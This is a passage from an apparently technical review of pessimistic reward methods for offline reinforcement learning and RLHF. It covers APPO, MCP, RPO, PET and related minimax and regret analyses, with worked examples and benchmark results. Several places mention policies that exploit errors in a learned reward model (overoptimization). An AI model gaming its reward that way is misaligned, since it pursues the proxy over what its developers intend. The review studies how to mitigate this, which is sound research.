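The same conversion applies to the fitting error. In the theorem's units, the code's penalty weight is roughly 100/0.03, or about 3,300, and the bound multiplies dist(r\*) by at least that much. This conversion is approximate because the code measures distance on 25-step segments and the theorem measures it on whole episodes. At these settings, the bound would be too loose to be informative about the trained policy even if the adversary were exact. A smaller weight would tighten the bound only while the weight stayed above the coverage constant,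 which nobody has measured for these tasks.

### Why success rates don't test the inner step

Both papers report tests of their methods on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent for four of the eight tasks with 500 comparisons. The baseline is a standard offline algorithm trained on the fitted reward, and the last column gives results for the same kind of algorithm trained on the true reward.

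| Task | Fitted reward | APPO | MCP | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 87 | 27 | 11 | 98 |
| Dial-turn | 61 | 81 | 39 | 75 |
| Button-press with a wall | 0.3 | 64 | 65 | 56 |
| Drawer-open | 98 | 88 | 99 | 100 |

Results vary widely from task to task. Over all eight tasks with 500 and 1,000 comparisons, Kang and Oh report an average rank of 2.1 for APPO among five methods, just ahead of the baseline's 2.3. Wang and Zhou compare six methods and report average ranks of 2.3 for MCP, 2.8 for APPO and 2.9 for the baseline.

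These numbers show that the methods can learn useful policies. The choice of data makes the test harder, because policies trained on it with random or constant rewards fail. But a success rate reflects the combined effect of the reward model, the value networks, the policy updates and the penalty weight. APPO beat training on the true reward in two of the tasks shown. Training on the true reward has no worst-case step, so APPO's advantage in those tasks must come from something other than accurate pessimism about the reward.

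A policy can also succeed when the inner gap is large, because the true reward may be much milder than the worst one. An exact adversary can make a policy too cautious to succeed, which may be what happened on the sweep task. Learning about the inner step from such experiments would require varying the effort spent on it while keeping everything else fixed, and neither paper reports such a comparison.

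### What "computationally efficient" means here

Kang and Oh call APPO computationally efficient. Wang and Zhou describe MCP as the first method with both a sample-complexity guarantee and a tractable algorithm when the data cover only some policies and the dynamics are unknown. Their case against FREEHAND is good, because its likelihood constraint involves the whole preference data set and its constrained problem sits inside a search over policies. The penalty removes the constraint, and the rounds remove the nesting because the adversary faces one fixed policy at a time. This leaves an ordinary loss that standard software can reduce by gradient descent. APPO trains in three to four hours on a single graphics card.

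In complexity theory, an algorithm is efficient if it is guaranteed to reach a given accuracy in a number of operations polynomial in the size of the problem. The theorem for APPO bounds the number of rounds instead. If returns lie between 0 and B, episodes last H steps and there are k actions, reaching a loss of ε takes on the order of B²H² log(k)/ε² rounds. With B = 1, H = 10, k = 4 and ε = 0.1, that is about 14,000 rounds, up to a constant. Each round includes one exact minimisation, and the theorem does not bound the number of operations this takes. Such a result is usually called oracle-efficient, because it counts calls to a solver that the proof assumes is available.

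Kang and Oh state that the inner problem is non-convex in general, but that gradient methods handle it efficiently when the value functions are neural networks. This describes practice fairly if "handle" means that training runs and gives good policies, but it does not bound ε_t. Wang and Zhou's comparison lists MCP and APPO as tractable to implement and FREEHAND as not, although gradient descent can also run the penalised version that Zhan and colleagues suggested. The real advance is in the newer theorems, which concern a penalised objective close to the one the code trains on. No method in this group has a solver guarantee for neural networks.

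For simple classes, the inner problem is convex, and the efficiency claim then holds in the stronger sense. If the dynamics are known and rewards are linear in known features, J is linear in the weights and dist(r) is an average of absolute values of linear functions. With linear constraints on the weights, the adversary's problem is a linear program, and a solver can certify ε_t in every round. APPO's search over value functions is also convex if they are linear in known features, but the theorem then requires the linear class to contain the value function of every policy under every reward. MCP's search over dynamics is harder because the probability of a trajectory is a product of transition probabilities, which generally makes the objective non-convex even when each step's model is simple.

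### A penalty in place of a search

Yu and colleagues avoid the search over rewards. Their method, caution, draws N responses from a language model and scores each as r̂ − λû, where û estimates how unreliable the reward model is on that response. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses and use its squared prediction error as û, because this error tends to be large on unusual responses. The penalty λû replaces the adversary, so an error in û has the same effect as an inner gap.

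The theory represents each response as a vector drawn from a normal distribution. The true reward is linear and depends only on the vector's component in a low-dimensional subspace. The fitted reward is correct on that subspace but also depends on the component outside it. If this spurious part of the fitted reward has the same variance as the true reward, choosing the response with the highest fitted reward loses on average about 29% of the best achievable value, regardless of the number of candidate responses N.

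Let u be the length of the part outside the subspace, and suppose the estimate û lies between (1 − c)u − ε and u + ε. If λ is at least the length of the spurious weight vector divided by 1 − c, the penalised score exceeds the true reward by at most λε. The selected response falls short of the best of the N by at most λ(ū + 2ε), where ū is the average u. One ε covers û being too high at the best response, and the other covers it being too low at the selected one. Dividing by 1 − c plays the same role as enlarging the set in the third section. If the spurious vector has length 0.9, c = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the smallest allowed λ is 1 and the errors in û add 0.10 to the bound. If c rises to 0.55, the smallest allowed λ is 2 and they add 0.20.

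This loss doesn't grow with N, while the best response improves roughly as √(2 log N), so the relative shortfall vanishes as N grows. To complete the theorem, Yu and colleagues must also show that training produces a good enough û. They prove this for linear and two-layer networks under what they call an idealised optimisation model, so this proof also assumes that training succeeds. They describe the setting as a simplified abstraction meant to build intuition.

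One of their experiments shows how much the quality of the uncertainty estimate matters. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, selecting among 512 responses per problem by the reward model alone gave 71.2% correct answers. Adding the penalty at a weight of 0.8 raised this to 81.0%. A penalty based on a predictor trained to copy the features of a random network reached only 74.9% at the same weight. An uncertainty estimate of the same general form but lower quality thus lost more than half of the gain.

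A second result bears on the condition on λ. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of unrelated reasoning tasks, the accuracy of the combined score fell from a peak of 18.5% to 11.0% at 512 responses, while selecting by the penalty alone kept accuracy at 22.1%. With the reward model alone, accuracy fell to 1.7%, so the model's errors were much larger there than on the maths problems, and a weight that was high enough for GSM8K was probably too low.

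## What guarantee remains if the adversary takes only a few steps per policy update?

An adversary that takes one or two gradient steps per policy update rarely finds the worst reward for the current policy. It can still support a guarantee if it carries its reward over from one update to the next. The guarantee covers all the policies of the training run together and depends on the adversary's regret over the whole run rather than its error at any one update.

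### Two regrets and a mixture

Suppose training lasts T rounds. In round t the policy is π_t, and the adversary returns a reward r_t in R, which may be far from the worst one. Two quantities measure how well each side did over the run:

Reg_adv = Σ J(π_t, r_t) − min over r in R of Σ J(π_t, r)

Reg_pol = max over π of Σ J(π, r_t) − Σ J(π_t, r_t).

The adversary's regret compares its rewards with the single fixed reward that would have been worst for the whole sequence of policies. The policy's regret compares the sequence with the single best policy for the rewards that came up. Let π̄ be the uniform mixture of the T policies, so J(π̄, r) is the average of J(π_t, r). Then, for any comparator π†,

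J_min(π̄) = (1/T) Σ J(π_t, r_t) − Reg_adv/T
≥ (1/T) Σ J(π†, r_t) − (Reg_adv + Reg_pol)/T
≥ J_min(π†) − (Reg_adv + Reg_pol)/T.

The first line is the definition of the adversary's regret, and the second follows from the definition of the policy's regret. The third holds because every r_t is in R. The mixture is therefore within (Reg_adv + Reg_pol)/T of the max-min value, and it falls short of the comparator by at most U(π†) + (Reg_adv + Reg_pol)/T. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) credits this link between regret and averages to 1999 work by Freund and Schapire.

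A regret of √T over 10,000 rounds is 100, which adds 0.01 to the bound after dividing by T. If both regrets are that size and the coverage term is 0.10, the bound on the loss is 0.12. Only the adversary's regret affects validity, because the average reported value minus Reg_adv/T is a lower bound on the mixture's true value.

None of this requires the adversary to do well in any single round. Suppose one plausible reward penalises long answers and another penalises flattery.

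| Policy | Value if length is bad | Value if flattery is bad | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | −0.8 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| Flattering answers | 1.2 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Each half the time | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Suppose the policy alternates between the first two rows while the adversary always returns the average of the two rewards. In every round, the estimated worst-case value is 0.2 but the true one is −0.8, so the inner gap is 1. Yet both regrets are zero, and the mixture's worst-case value is 0.2.

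Stale answers can cancel in the same way. In the earlier example, the policy turns 5 degrees per update while the adversary's error vector turns 3. The policy makes five full turns in 360 updates, so no fixed error lowers its average value. The reported penalties also sum to zero over those updates, so the adversary's regret is zero. But this does not guarantee anything about the individual policy at update 90, whose value the stale error raises by 1.

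The argument also covers the penalty form, where the bound contained the average of ε_t, the amount by which the penalised objective at r_t exceeds its value at r\*. Since r\* is one of the fixed rewards in the comparison, that average is at most the adversary's regret on the penalised objective divided by T. The argument therefore doesn't need the exact minimiser used in the theorems for APPO and MCP.

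### One gradient step per round

Gradient descent has low regret when R is convex and J is linear in the reward's weights. In each round, the adversary takes one step that lowers the current policy's value and, if the step leaves R, moves to the nearest point in R. Let diam be the largest distance between two members of R, and let G now be the greatest length of the gradient. With steps of length at most diam/√T, the regret is at most G · diam · √T, however the policies are chosen. Zinkevich proved this in 2003.

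Ben-Tal and colleagues built a robust optimisation method on this result. In terms of rewards, the decision is a policy, the uncertain parameter is a reward in R, and the constraint is J(π, r) ≥ v for a target value v. Each round has two parts:

1. The adversary takes one projected gradient step from its previous reward.
2. An ordinary solver trains a policy against the new reward until its value is at least v − ε, or reports that no policy reaches v.

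If the solver reports failure, no policy reaches v under every reward in R, because the reward it failed on is in R. Otherwise the method runs for G² · diam² / ε² rounds and returns the average of its decisions, which here is the mixture of the policies. The average reported value is at least v − ε, and the adversary's regret per round is at most ε, so the mixture's worst-case value is at least v − 2ε. A binary search over v finds the highest target the method can reach.

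The four-action example shows why carrying the reward over matters. For simplicity, fix w at 0.05, so that only u is uncertain, between −2 and 2. Then G = 1 and diam = 4, and the prescribed step for 10,000 rounds is 0.04. The adversary starts at the fitted value u = 2, where the solver picks A because it has the highest value. Each round lowers u by 0.04. After 50 rounds u reaches 0, where A and D tie, and the solver picks D from then on, assuming it breaks ties in favor of D. The mixture contains A for 0.5% of the rounds, so its worst-case value is 0.04, compared with 0.05 for D alone. The loss is therefore 0.01, within the 0.04 that the theory allows.

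The adversary never reaches A's worst case, u = −2, but it only has to push u low enough for the policy to leave A. If it restarted from the fitted reward in every round, one step would only ever take u to 1.96, the solver would choose A forever, and the regret would be 3.96 per round. MCP's implementation does restart every round, though it may take more than one step. APPO's implementation carries its weights over.

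The number of rounds depends on the size of R and not directly on the number of weights. If collecting four times as many comparisons halves the width of R in every direction, the developer can halve ε without adding rounds. But if the data never cover some directions, R stays as wide there as the reward class allows, and halving ε takes four times as many rounds.

### Sets that are not convex

Gradient steps can fail if R isn't convex. The 4ε result of Ben-Tal and colleagues, from the third section, covers that case by using an approximate solver that responds to all past policies plus random noise. The noise ensures that the distribution of the solver's answer changes only slightly from round to round. Without it, one more round could switch the answer from one end of R to the other, and the policy could gain from every switch.

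The solver may miss the minimum by ε in each round. Ben-Tal and colleagues prove that these errors add at most 2ε per round to the adversary's regret, beyond a term that grows like √T. Their proof gives a total of (T + 2)ε, which is close to ε per round when T is large. An inexact solver therefore weakens the guarantee about as much here as in the single-search analysis, but the solver has to search all of R globally.

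The 4ε result needs a correction. The regret bound assumes that each round's policy doesn't depend on that round's noise, but the algorithm trains the policy against the reward that the noise produced. Suppose R contains only the two rewards in the table above. Whichever one the adversary draws, the solver finds a policy worth 1.2 under it, so a target of 1.2 looks attainable in every round, but the mixture's worst-case value is at most 0.2. Training each policy against the average of many draws removes the problem, up to sampling error, because J is linear in the reward and the policy can no longer exploit a single draw.

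### Cheap steps on both sides

Ben-Tal and colleagues' method requires little computation for the adversary but trains a policy almost from scratch in every round, which would mean 10,000 training runs in the example above. In *Online First-Order Framework for Robust Convex Optimization*, Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan let the decision-maker take a single gradient step too. Their method needs the two average regrets to sum to at most ε, which takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds if both problems are convex. It can reduce the number of arithmetic operations, relative to the earlier method, by a factor of up to order 1/(ε² log(1/ε)). In their tests on robust portfolio problems, methods that solve a full problem in each round were faster for small problems, and the gradient method was faster for large ones.

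Their framework also covers an adversary that runs a solver in each round. If the solver always comes within a given tolerance of the minimum, the adversary's regret per round is at most that tolerance, regardless of the number of rounds. The near-minimiser of the third section is therefore a special case that meets a stricter condition than the proof requires.

A developer who has bounds on both regrets can check progress during training. Let V̄ be the average reported value so far. The mixture's worst-case value is at least V̄ − Reg_adv/T, and no policy has a worst-case value above V̄ + Reg_pol/T.

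Other problems allow faster progress or use the same reduction:

- Postek and Shtern (2021), in *First-order algorithms for robust optimization problems via convex-concave saddle-point Lagrangian reformulation*, need only about 1/ε rounds when the constraints are linear in both the decision and the uncertain parameter. J has this form if the policy is a table of response probabilities and the reward is linear in its weights. Their method also avoids the binary search over v.
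- Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the two-regret argument to learning a reward from demonstrations. For linear rewards, gradient steps give the reward player a regret of order √K over K rounds, and the policy player may use an approximate solver or small updates.

Errors in policy training enter through the policy's regret. Chen, Lucier and colleagues analysed them in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, where the adversary chooses among m loss functions. It gives each one a weight that grows exponentially with the losses it has inflicted so far, and an approximate solver then minimises the weighted average. Translated to rewards with values between 0 and 1, and to a solver with an additive error of η, the mixture's worst-case value is within

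η + √(2 log m / T)

of the best possible. The error η neither grows nor shrinks with the number of rounds. At T = 10,000, the second term is about 0.018 for five rewards and 0.053 for a million, although the adversary must evaluate every reward on the list in each round. The solver here sees the whole weighted average and not one sampled reward, so the difficulty with random draws doesn't arise.

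### A game over uncertain preferences

*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee of this type for uncertainty about preferences rather than rewards. For each pair of responses, the adversary can change the probability that people prefer the first, within a divergence budget ρ. It also chooses a competing policy. The main policy is trained to maximise its win rate against the worst combination of the two, with KL terms that keep both policies near a reference. The setup does not require a reward function to exist, so preferences may be cyclic.

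Even for a fixed main policy, finding the worst combination can be NP-hard. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues therefore solve a substitute game in which a price γ on the divergence replaces the hard budget. All four quantities (the two policies, the preference probabilities and the price) take one step per round, with each step corrected by the change in the gradient since the last round. After T rounds, the averaged main policy is within

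(a constant of order 1/δ)/T + ρ · γ_min + δ

of the best robust value. Here δ keeps the preference probabilities away from 0 and 1, and γ_min is the lowest price the algorithm allows. If δ shrinks like 1/√T, the first and last terms do too. The middle term is the price of replacing the original problem, and more rounds don't reduce it unless a further condition makes the two games equivalent.

That term can be large. The theorem requires γ_min to be at least 1/(4τ), where τ is the weight on the KL terms. In the paper's small tabular games τ is 0.05, and at a budget of ρ = 0.2 the middle term is at least 1, which is the whole range of a win rate. The policies did far better than that bound. After 2,000 iterations they were on average 0.0014 below the best robust value, compared with about 0.032 for a method that ignores the uncertainty. But those runs solved the inner problem exactly, and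 Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues say that none of their experiments verifies the guarantee. The theorem covers finite lists of responses, while their language-model experiments use a sampled version of the algorithm.

### Where neural networks break the argument

The two-regret inequality holds for any reward class, but the proof that the adversary's regret is low no longer applies when rewards are neural. In the one-unit network from the second section, gradient descent never changes the parameters, and the inner gap is 2. If the policy keeps choosing the same responses, the adversary's regret is also 2 per round, however many rounds are played.

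Adding random noise helps only if the adversary also has a global solver. *Solving Robust MDPs through No-Regret Dynamics* (2023) handles non-convex losses with perturbed methods whose regret bounds depend on an oracle that approximately minimises any loss it is given. For a neural reward, such an oracle would already solve the worst-case step. A linear reward on frozen features avoids this problem, provided that r\* is linear in those features.

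The gradients must also be bounded. Feature vectors of bounded length ensure this for linear rewards, but a neural network's gradient can be very large, and the number of rounds needed grows with the square of the gradient bound G. Sampling noise does less harm. If the adversary computes an unbiased estimate of its gradient from a fresh batch in each round, the errors partly cancel and add only another term of order √T to the regret for a linear reward.

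Optimizing the policy is also difficult, because its value is generally not concave in a network's weights. Liu and colleagues have an exact worst-case reward in the tabular setting, yet the convergence result they cite for their alternating method guarantees only an approximate stationary point, where small changes no longer help much. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) states the two-regret bound for convex problems and then describes it as an "optimization principle" when the policy is a deep network. That description is also fair for neural adversaries, where the bound motivates an algorithm but doesn't guarantee the quality of its result.

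### The mixture and the last policy

The guarantee doesn't cover the last policy, which is the one developers normally deploy. In the table of long and flattering answers, every policy in the sequence has a worst-case value of −0.8, while the mixture's is 0.2, so picking the best round wouldn't help either. Chen, Lucier and colleagues prove that finding a single unmixed solution with a comparable guarantee is NP-hard in general, even with linear losses and an exact solver for every weighted average of them.

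Further training also does not necessarily bring the last policy closer to the mixture. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) notes that for a large class of standard algorithms, including mirror descent, the last iterate fails to converge even when the average of the iterates does. For a large family of games, it gives a general way to turn the averages of one algorithm into the last iterates of another. Applying this to a language model would still require a single network that represents the average policy.

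Papers on language models often prove a result for the average policy but run the last iterate. *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (2024) analyses a modified version of its practical algorithm that returns average policies. In *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic*, Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) give a pessimistic method for preference data. Their theorem assumes that the method finds an exact penalised minimiser in every round and returns the uniform mixture of the policies. In practice, they ran three rounds on a 7-billion-parameter model and evaluated each round's policy separately. The average benchmark score rose from 60.1 for the starting model to 63.1, 64.4 and 64.5 after successive rounds.

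Those scores show that the method trains useful models, but the theorem has little bearing on them. Its optimisation term shrinks like 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the optimal policy has a KL divergence of 1 from the initial one, the term is about 0.58 after three rounds, before constant factors. The experiment also used a penalty weight of 1, whereas the theorem requires a weight that grows with the square root of the number of comparisons.

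Strong regularisation can make the last policy converge. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) studies a game between two policies with a KL penalty and a known preference model, and proves that the last policy approaches the equilibrium at a rate of 1/T. This removes the need for a mixture, but the equilibrium is that of the penalised game, which has no uncertain reward.

Last-iterate results can also require much smaller errors than the mixture's guarantee does. *COMAL* (2024) proves that the last policy converges when each round's subproblem is solved only approximately, provided that the error in round t is at most a constant divided by t⁴. The error allowed in round 10 is therefore one ten-thousandth of that allowed in round 1. The mixture's guarantee still holds with a constant error in every round, which is added to the bound.

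A developer could deploy the mixture by saving the policies and drawing one at random for each response. Storing 10,000 language models is impractical, but a random sample of 100 may be enough. In the example, the share of long-answer policies in the sample would typically be off by about 5 percentage points, which lowers the worst-case value from 0.2 to about 0.1. The guarantee would still cover only the average over draws, so half the requests would go to a policy whose value might be −0.8.

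Training one network to imitate the mixture's responses avoids the storage. If the network's response probabilities are within 1% of the mixture's in total variation, and rewards for the same prompt differ by at most 4, the imitation changes J by at most 0.04 under any reward in R. This error adds to the two regrets. In the four-action example, an error of 0.04 would cancel the mixture's entire worst-case advantage.

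## What changes if the pessimistic reward is trained first and the policy afterwards?

The methods so far search for a worst reward for each policy or update the policy and reward together. Some newer methods first look for the reward in R under which even the best policy earns as little as possible, then train a policy on that fixed reward with ordinary reinforcement learning. The second stage can use standard software, and the reward no longer changes while the policy trains. But a tiny error in the reward can produce a policy with no worst-case protection, even in convex problems where the worst reward for a given policy is easy to find.

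### When the two orders have the same value

The max-min rule computes the maximum over policies of the minimum of J(π, r) over rewards. A reward-first method computes the minimum over rewards of the maximum over policies. This min-max value is never below the max-min value, because for any reward in R, the best policy for that reward earns at least as much under it as the max-min policy does. A reward-first method therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case value that any policy can achieve, and an error in its reward search can only raise that bound.

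Suppose nobody has compared two responses, and the plausible rewards for them range from (1, 0) to (0, 1), always summing to 1. Values are relative to a baseline worth 0 under every reward. A policy that gives the first response with probability p has a worst-case value equal to the smaller of p and 1 − p, so the max-min policy gives each response half the time and has a worst-case value of 0.5. If the reward is chosen first, the best policy for (t, 1 − t) has a value equal to the larger of t and 1 − t. This is lowest at (0.5, 0.5), where it is also 0.5, so both orders give the same value.

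The classical minimax theorem guarantees this equality when R is convex, closed and bounded, policies can mix responses freely, and J is linear in both arguments. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a reward-first method called RPO, uses a weaker condition from a 1953 theorem by Ky Fan. For any two rewards in the class and any weights, the class must contain a single reward whose objective value under every policy is no higher than the weighted average of the two rewards' values. Convex classes such as linear rewards meet this condition, but neural networks of a fixed size generally don't.

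The max-min and min-max values can differ widely if R is not convex. Suppose R contains only the two end points, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The max-min policy still mixes the two responses equally and has a worst-case value of 0.5. But under either reward alone, some policy achieves 1, so the min-max value is 1, and the second stage trains a policy that always gives one response and has a worst-case value of 0. As the second section explained, adding all weighted averages to a finite list of rewards makes no difference when the policy comes first, but it changes the result when the reward comes first, so a developer with an ensemble has to search over the averages as well as the members.

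### Equal values, different policies

Even when the values are equal, the second stage may not return the max-min policy. Under the reward (0.5, 0.5), every policy earns 0.5. The equal mixture is therefore optimal, but so is a policy that always gives the first response, which has a worst-case value of 0. The minimax theorem guarantees that the max-min policy is among the best policies for the min-max reward, but other policies can be equally good for that reward without being max-min policies.

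In practice the first stage will also find the reward only approximately. Suppose it returns (0.51, 0.49). A greedy second stage then always gives the first response and reports a value of 0.51, while the worst-case value is 0. The reported value is within 0.01 of the min-max value, but the inner gap at the returned policy is 0.51. A smaller error doesn't help, because (0.500001, 0.499999) leads to the same policy.

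Such near-ties are common because the first stage tends to create them. It lowers the value of the best policy until another policy does equally well, after which moving further in the same direction gains little. In the four-action example, with w fixed at 0.05 as in the previous section, gradient descent lowers u from 2 in steps of 0.04. A is the best action while u is positive. Once u falls below 0, D is best, and the value of the best policy no longer depends on u. If the search stops at u = 0.04, it returns a reward under which A is worth 0.09 and D 0.05, so the second stage picks A, whose worst-case value is −1.95. If the search continues to u = −0.04, the second stage picks D.

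An error is harmless if one policy is clearly best under the returned reward and that policy is also the max-min policy. The first stage does not ensure this.

### How a KL penalty repairs the second stage

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for a KL penalty, which is that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward's errors. In a reward-first method, the penalty also makes the best policy for each reward unique and makes that policy change gradually with the reward.

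Write the regularised objective in penalty form as

F(π, r) = J(π, r) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ · m(r),

where the KL divergence is an average over prompts and m(r) is the misfit to the comparisons. For a fixed reward r, the best policy π_r is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). Liu and colleagues show that any other policy falls short of it by exactly β times a KL divergence:

F(π_r, r) − F(π, r) = β · KL(π ‖ π_r).

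Now suppose the problem has a saddle point, a pair (π₀, r₀) in which π₀ is the best policy for r₀ and r₀ is the worst reward for π₀. Then π₀ is the max-min policy and r₀ the min-max reward. Let the first stage return a reward r₁ whose best achievable value is within ε of the minimum, and let π₁ be the best policy for r₁. Then

β · KL(π₀ ‖ π₁) = F(π₁, r₁) − F(π₀, r₁)
≤ F(π₁, r₁) − F(π₀, r₀)
≤ ε.

The second line holds because r₀ is the worst reward for π₀, and the third because F(π₁, r₁) is the best achievable value under r₁. The KL divergence from the max-min policy to the returned one is therefore at most ε/β. By Pinsker's inequality, the total absolute difference between their response probabilities is at most √(2ε/β).

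In the two-response example with a uniform reference and β = 0.1, the reward (0.51, 0.49) gives the first response a probability of about 55% instead of 100%. The policy's worst-case value is 0.45, close to the max-min value of 0.5. Here ε is about 0.0005, so the bound on the total difference is 0.1. The actual difference is just under that, so the square root in the bound reflects how the difference actually behaves. The loss of 0.05 in worst-case value is about a hundred times the first-stage error ε.

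| β | Probability of first response | Reported value | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.51 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 88% | 0.508 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.501 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 50.5% | 0.500 | 0.495 |

The reported values leave out the KL penalty. They are almost the same in every row, so a developer can't tell from them which policy is safe.

The penalty also helps the first stage. In the four-action example with β = 0.1 and a uniform reference, the regularised policy still gives A and B a combined probability of about 40% when u reaches −0.04. Lowering u further therefore reduces the policy's value, so gradient descent continues until A and B are rare.

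The argument needs the saddle point. If the min-max value exceeds the max-min value by Γ, the same steps bound the KL divergence by (Γ + ε)/β. A set containing only the two end-point rewards isn't convex, and a KL penalty with β = 0.1 can't make up for that. In this case Γ is about 0.43, and the returned policy gives one response more than 99.99% of the time.

If policy training on r₁ falls short of the best value by η, the trained policy differs from π₁ by up to √(2η/β), in addition to the difference between π₁ and π₀. In the earlier analysis of max-min methods, the outer error η entered the bound directly, without a square root.

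### What the penalty costs

A larger β makes the policy less sensitive to errors but keeps it closer to the reference. In the theorem for RPO, this adds β times the comparator's KL divergence from the reference to the loss. Call that divergence K, and suppose the true rewards of two responses to the same prompt differ by at most B. Together with the coverage term U, the loss against the comparator is at most

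U + β · K + (B/2) · √(2ε/β).

The best β for this bound is proportional to the cube root of ε, and so is the resulting sum of the last two terms. Making that sum ten times smaller requires a first-stage error a thousand times smaller.

Liu and colleagues set β to 1/√N for N comparisons, so that the error the penalty adds shrinks at the usual statistical rate. Their theorem assumes an exact solution. When B = 1, the last term shrinks at the same rate only if ε is at most 2/N^(3/2), which is about 0.00000014 for 60,000 comparisons. A max-min method only needs an inner error of order 1/√N, or about 0.004 for the same number of comparisons.

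Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, replaced the KL term with a weighted entropy term, which rewards policies for spreading probability over many responses. They state that this term must be non-zero for the two orders to be equivalent, because it makes the objective strictly concave in the policy. If each response's weight is the inverse of its length, the entropy term grows only with the logarithms of the vocabulary size and the maximum response length, whereas a comparator's KL divergence can be unbounded.

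Staying close to a reference isn't a substitute for the pessimistic reward, though. Rashidinejad and Tian constructed problems with three responses in which the data cover the best response well but, as in the four-action example, a single lucky comparison can make a bad one look good. At every sample size, several methods that penalise divergence from the reference have at least about a 10% chance of losing more than 0.15 in these problems. Rashidinejad and Tian's own pessimistic method finds the best policy in them if its pessimism term has enough weight.

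### RPO removes the separate reward model

RPO uses the KL penalty to turn the problem into a single training loss. For a fixed reward, the inner maximum has a closed form, so only the search over rewards remains. Conversely, every policy π is the best policy for the reward β · log(π/π_ref), up to a constant for each prompt that can't be determined from comparisons. Liu and colleagues replace the reward with this expression and train the language model itself.

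The loss then combines the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss, which fits a policy to comparisons without a separate reward model, with an imitation loss, which raises the probability of responses from a baseline policy. J subtracts the value of this baseline policy. In the experiments, the baseline is the distribution of preferred responses in the data. The imitation loss comes directly from the adversary's attempt to lower the best achievable value.

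An example with three responses shows the effect of the imitation loss. Their true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the data contain a single comparison, in which the best response beat the middle one. DPO pushes the probability of the middle response to zero but doesn't determine how the remaining probability is split between the other two, so the worst response may get half. The imitation loss raises the probability of the best response to 1.

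Because the language model represents both the reward and its best policy, RPO has no second-stage error. The first-stage error ε remains, and the scaling of the loss makes it easy to underestimate. The loss multiplies the pessimistic part by a small weight, so bounding the KL divergence means dividing the error in the loss by both that weight and β. For one of the two models in the experiments, the weight was 0.005 and β was 0.01, so an error of 0.0001 in the loss allows a KL divergence of 2. The bound on the total difference between the policies is then also 2, which is the largest difference possible, so the bound gives no information.

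In experiments with two models of about 7 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred RPO's answers to DPO's in 56% of 150 comparisons for one model and 54% for the other. With a standard error of about 4 percentage points, neither result alone rules out a tie. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation marked out of 10, rose from 7.28 to 7.38 for one model and from 7.69 to 7.92 for the other. These gains suggest that the imitation loss is useful, but they don't show how close training came to a saddle point or whether one exists for these networks.

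### PET removes the penalty

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* that a KL penalty makes a pessimistic method too cautious. Their method, PET, fine-tunes an ordinary reward model to give low values to the policy it rates highest, while still fitting the comparisons. A developer can then train a policy greedily on the fine-tuned reward model.

PET simplifies the first stage by restricting the policy to best-of-n sampling from a base model. For any reward, the best such policy ranks the responses by that reward, so finding the inner maximum requires no policy training. PET samples the responses, computes the loss and takes a gradient step on the reward model.

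The theorem assumes that the first stage finds the exact min-max reward, and bounds how much worse the best-of-n policy for that reward can be than any other best-of-n policy that the data cover. Unlike the bound for RPO, this one has no term for the KL penalty, which Xu and colleagues present as an advantage.

The proof in the appendix splits the loss into three parts, as in the first section. It bounds the overestimate at the returned policy using the claim that the min-max reward is also the worst reward for that policy. This holds at a saddle point, but the proof doesn't show that the returned pair is one. In the two-response example, (0.5, 0.5) is the exact min-max reward, but the worst reward for a policy that always gives the first response is (0, 1).

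*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in a reward-first method that keeps the KL penalty, the min-max reward is the worst one for the policy trained on it. With the penalty, each reward has a unique best policy. By Danskin's theorem, a small change in the reward then changes the best achievable value at the same rate as it changes the value of the current best policy. At the min-max reward, no small change can lower the best achievable value, so none can lower the current policy's value. Because the objective is convex in the reward, no large change can lower it. Without the penalty, several policies can be tied for best, so the two rates can differ and the argument fails.

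Even with a saddle point, Cen and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee than the one for the max-min rule. For linear rewards, their bound on the loss depends on how well the data cover not only the comparator but also the returned policy, which a developer doesn't know in advance.

### Does a finite number of samples help?

Best-of-n sampling limits how far the policy can move from the base model. Choosing the best of n responses makes any particular response at most n times as likely as it is under the base model, so the policy's KL divergence from the base model is at most log n. Xu and colleagues describe a small n as a limited form of KL regularisation.

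But even with a limit on the distance, a small error in the reward can change the policy abruptly. With a uniform base model and the reward (0.51, 0.49), the first response is chosen unless all n draws are the second response, so its probability is 1 − 2^(−n). At n = 2 the policy is 75/25 and secures 0.25. At n = 64, the number used in PET's main experiments, it secures practically nothing. An even smaller error would give the same result, whereas under a KL penalty a smaller error moves the policy less.

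The exact min-max reward can fail too. Suppose the base model gives the first response 90% of the time, n is 64, and ties go to the earliest draw. The min-max reward is still (0.5, 0.5), so all draws tie and PET returns the base model's 90/10 policy. The reported value is 0.5, but the worst-case value is 0.1. The equal mixture would have a worst-case value of 0.5, but it isn't a best-of-64 policy for any reward in the set. The minimax theorem doesn't apply here because the best-of-n policies don't form a convex set.

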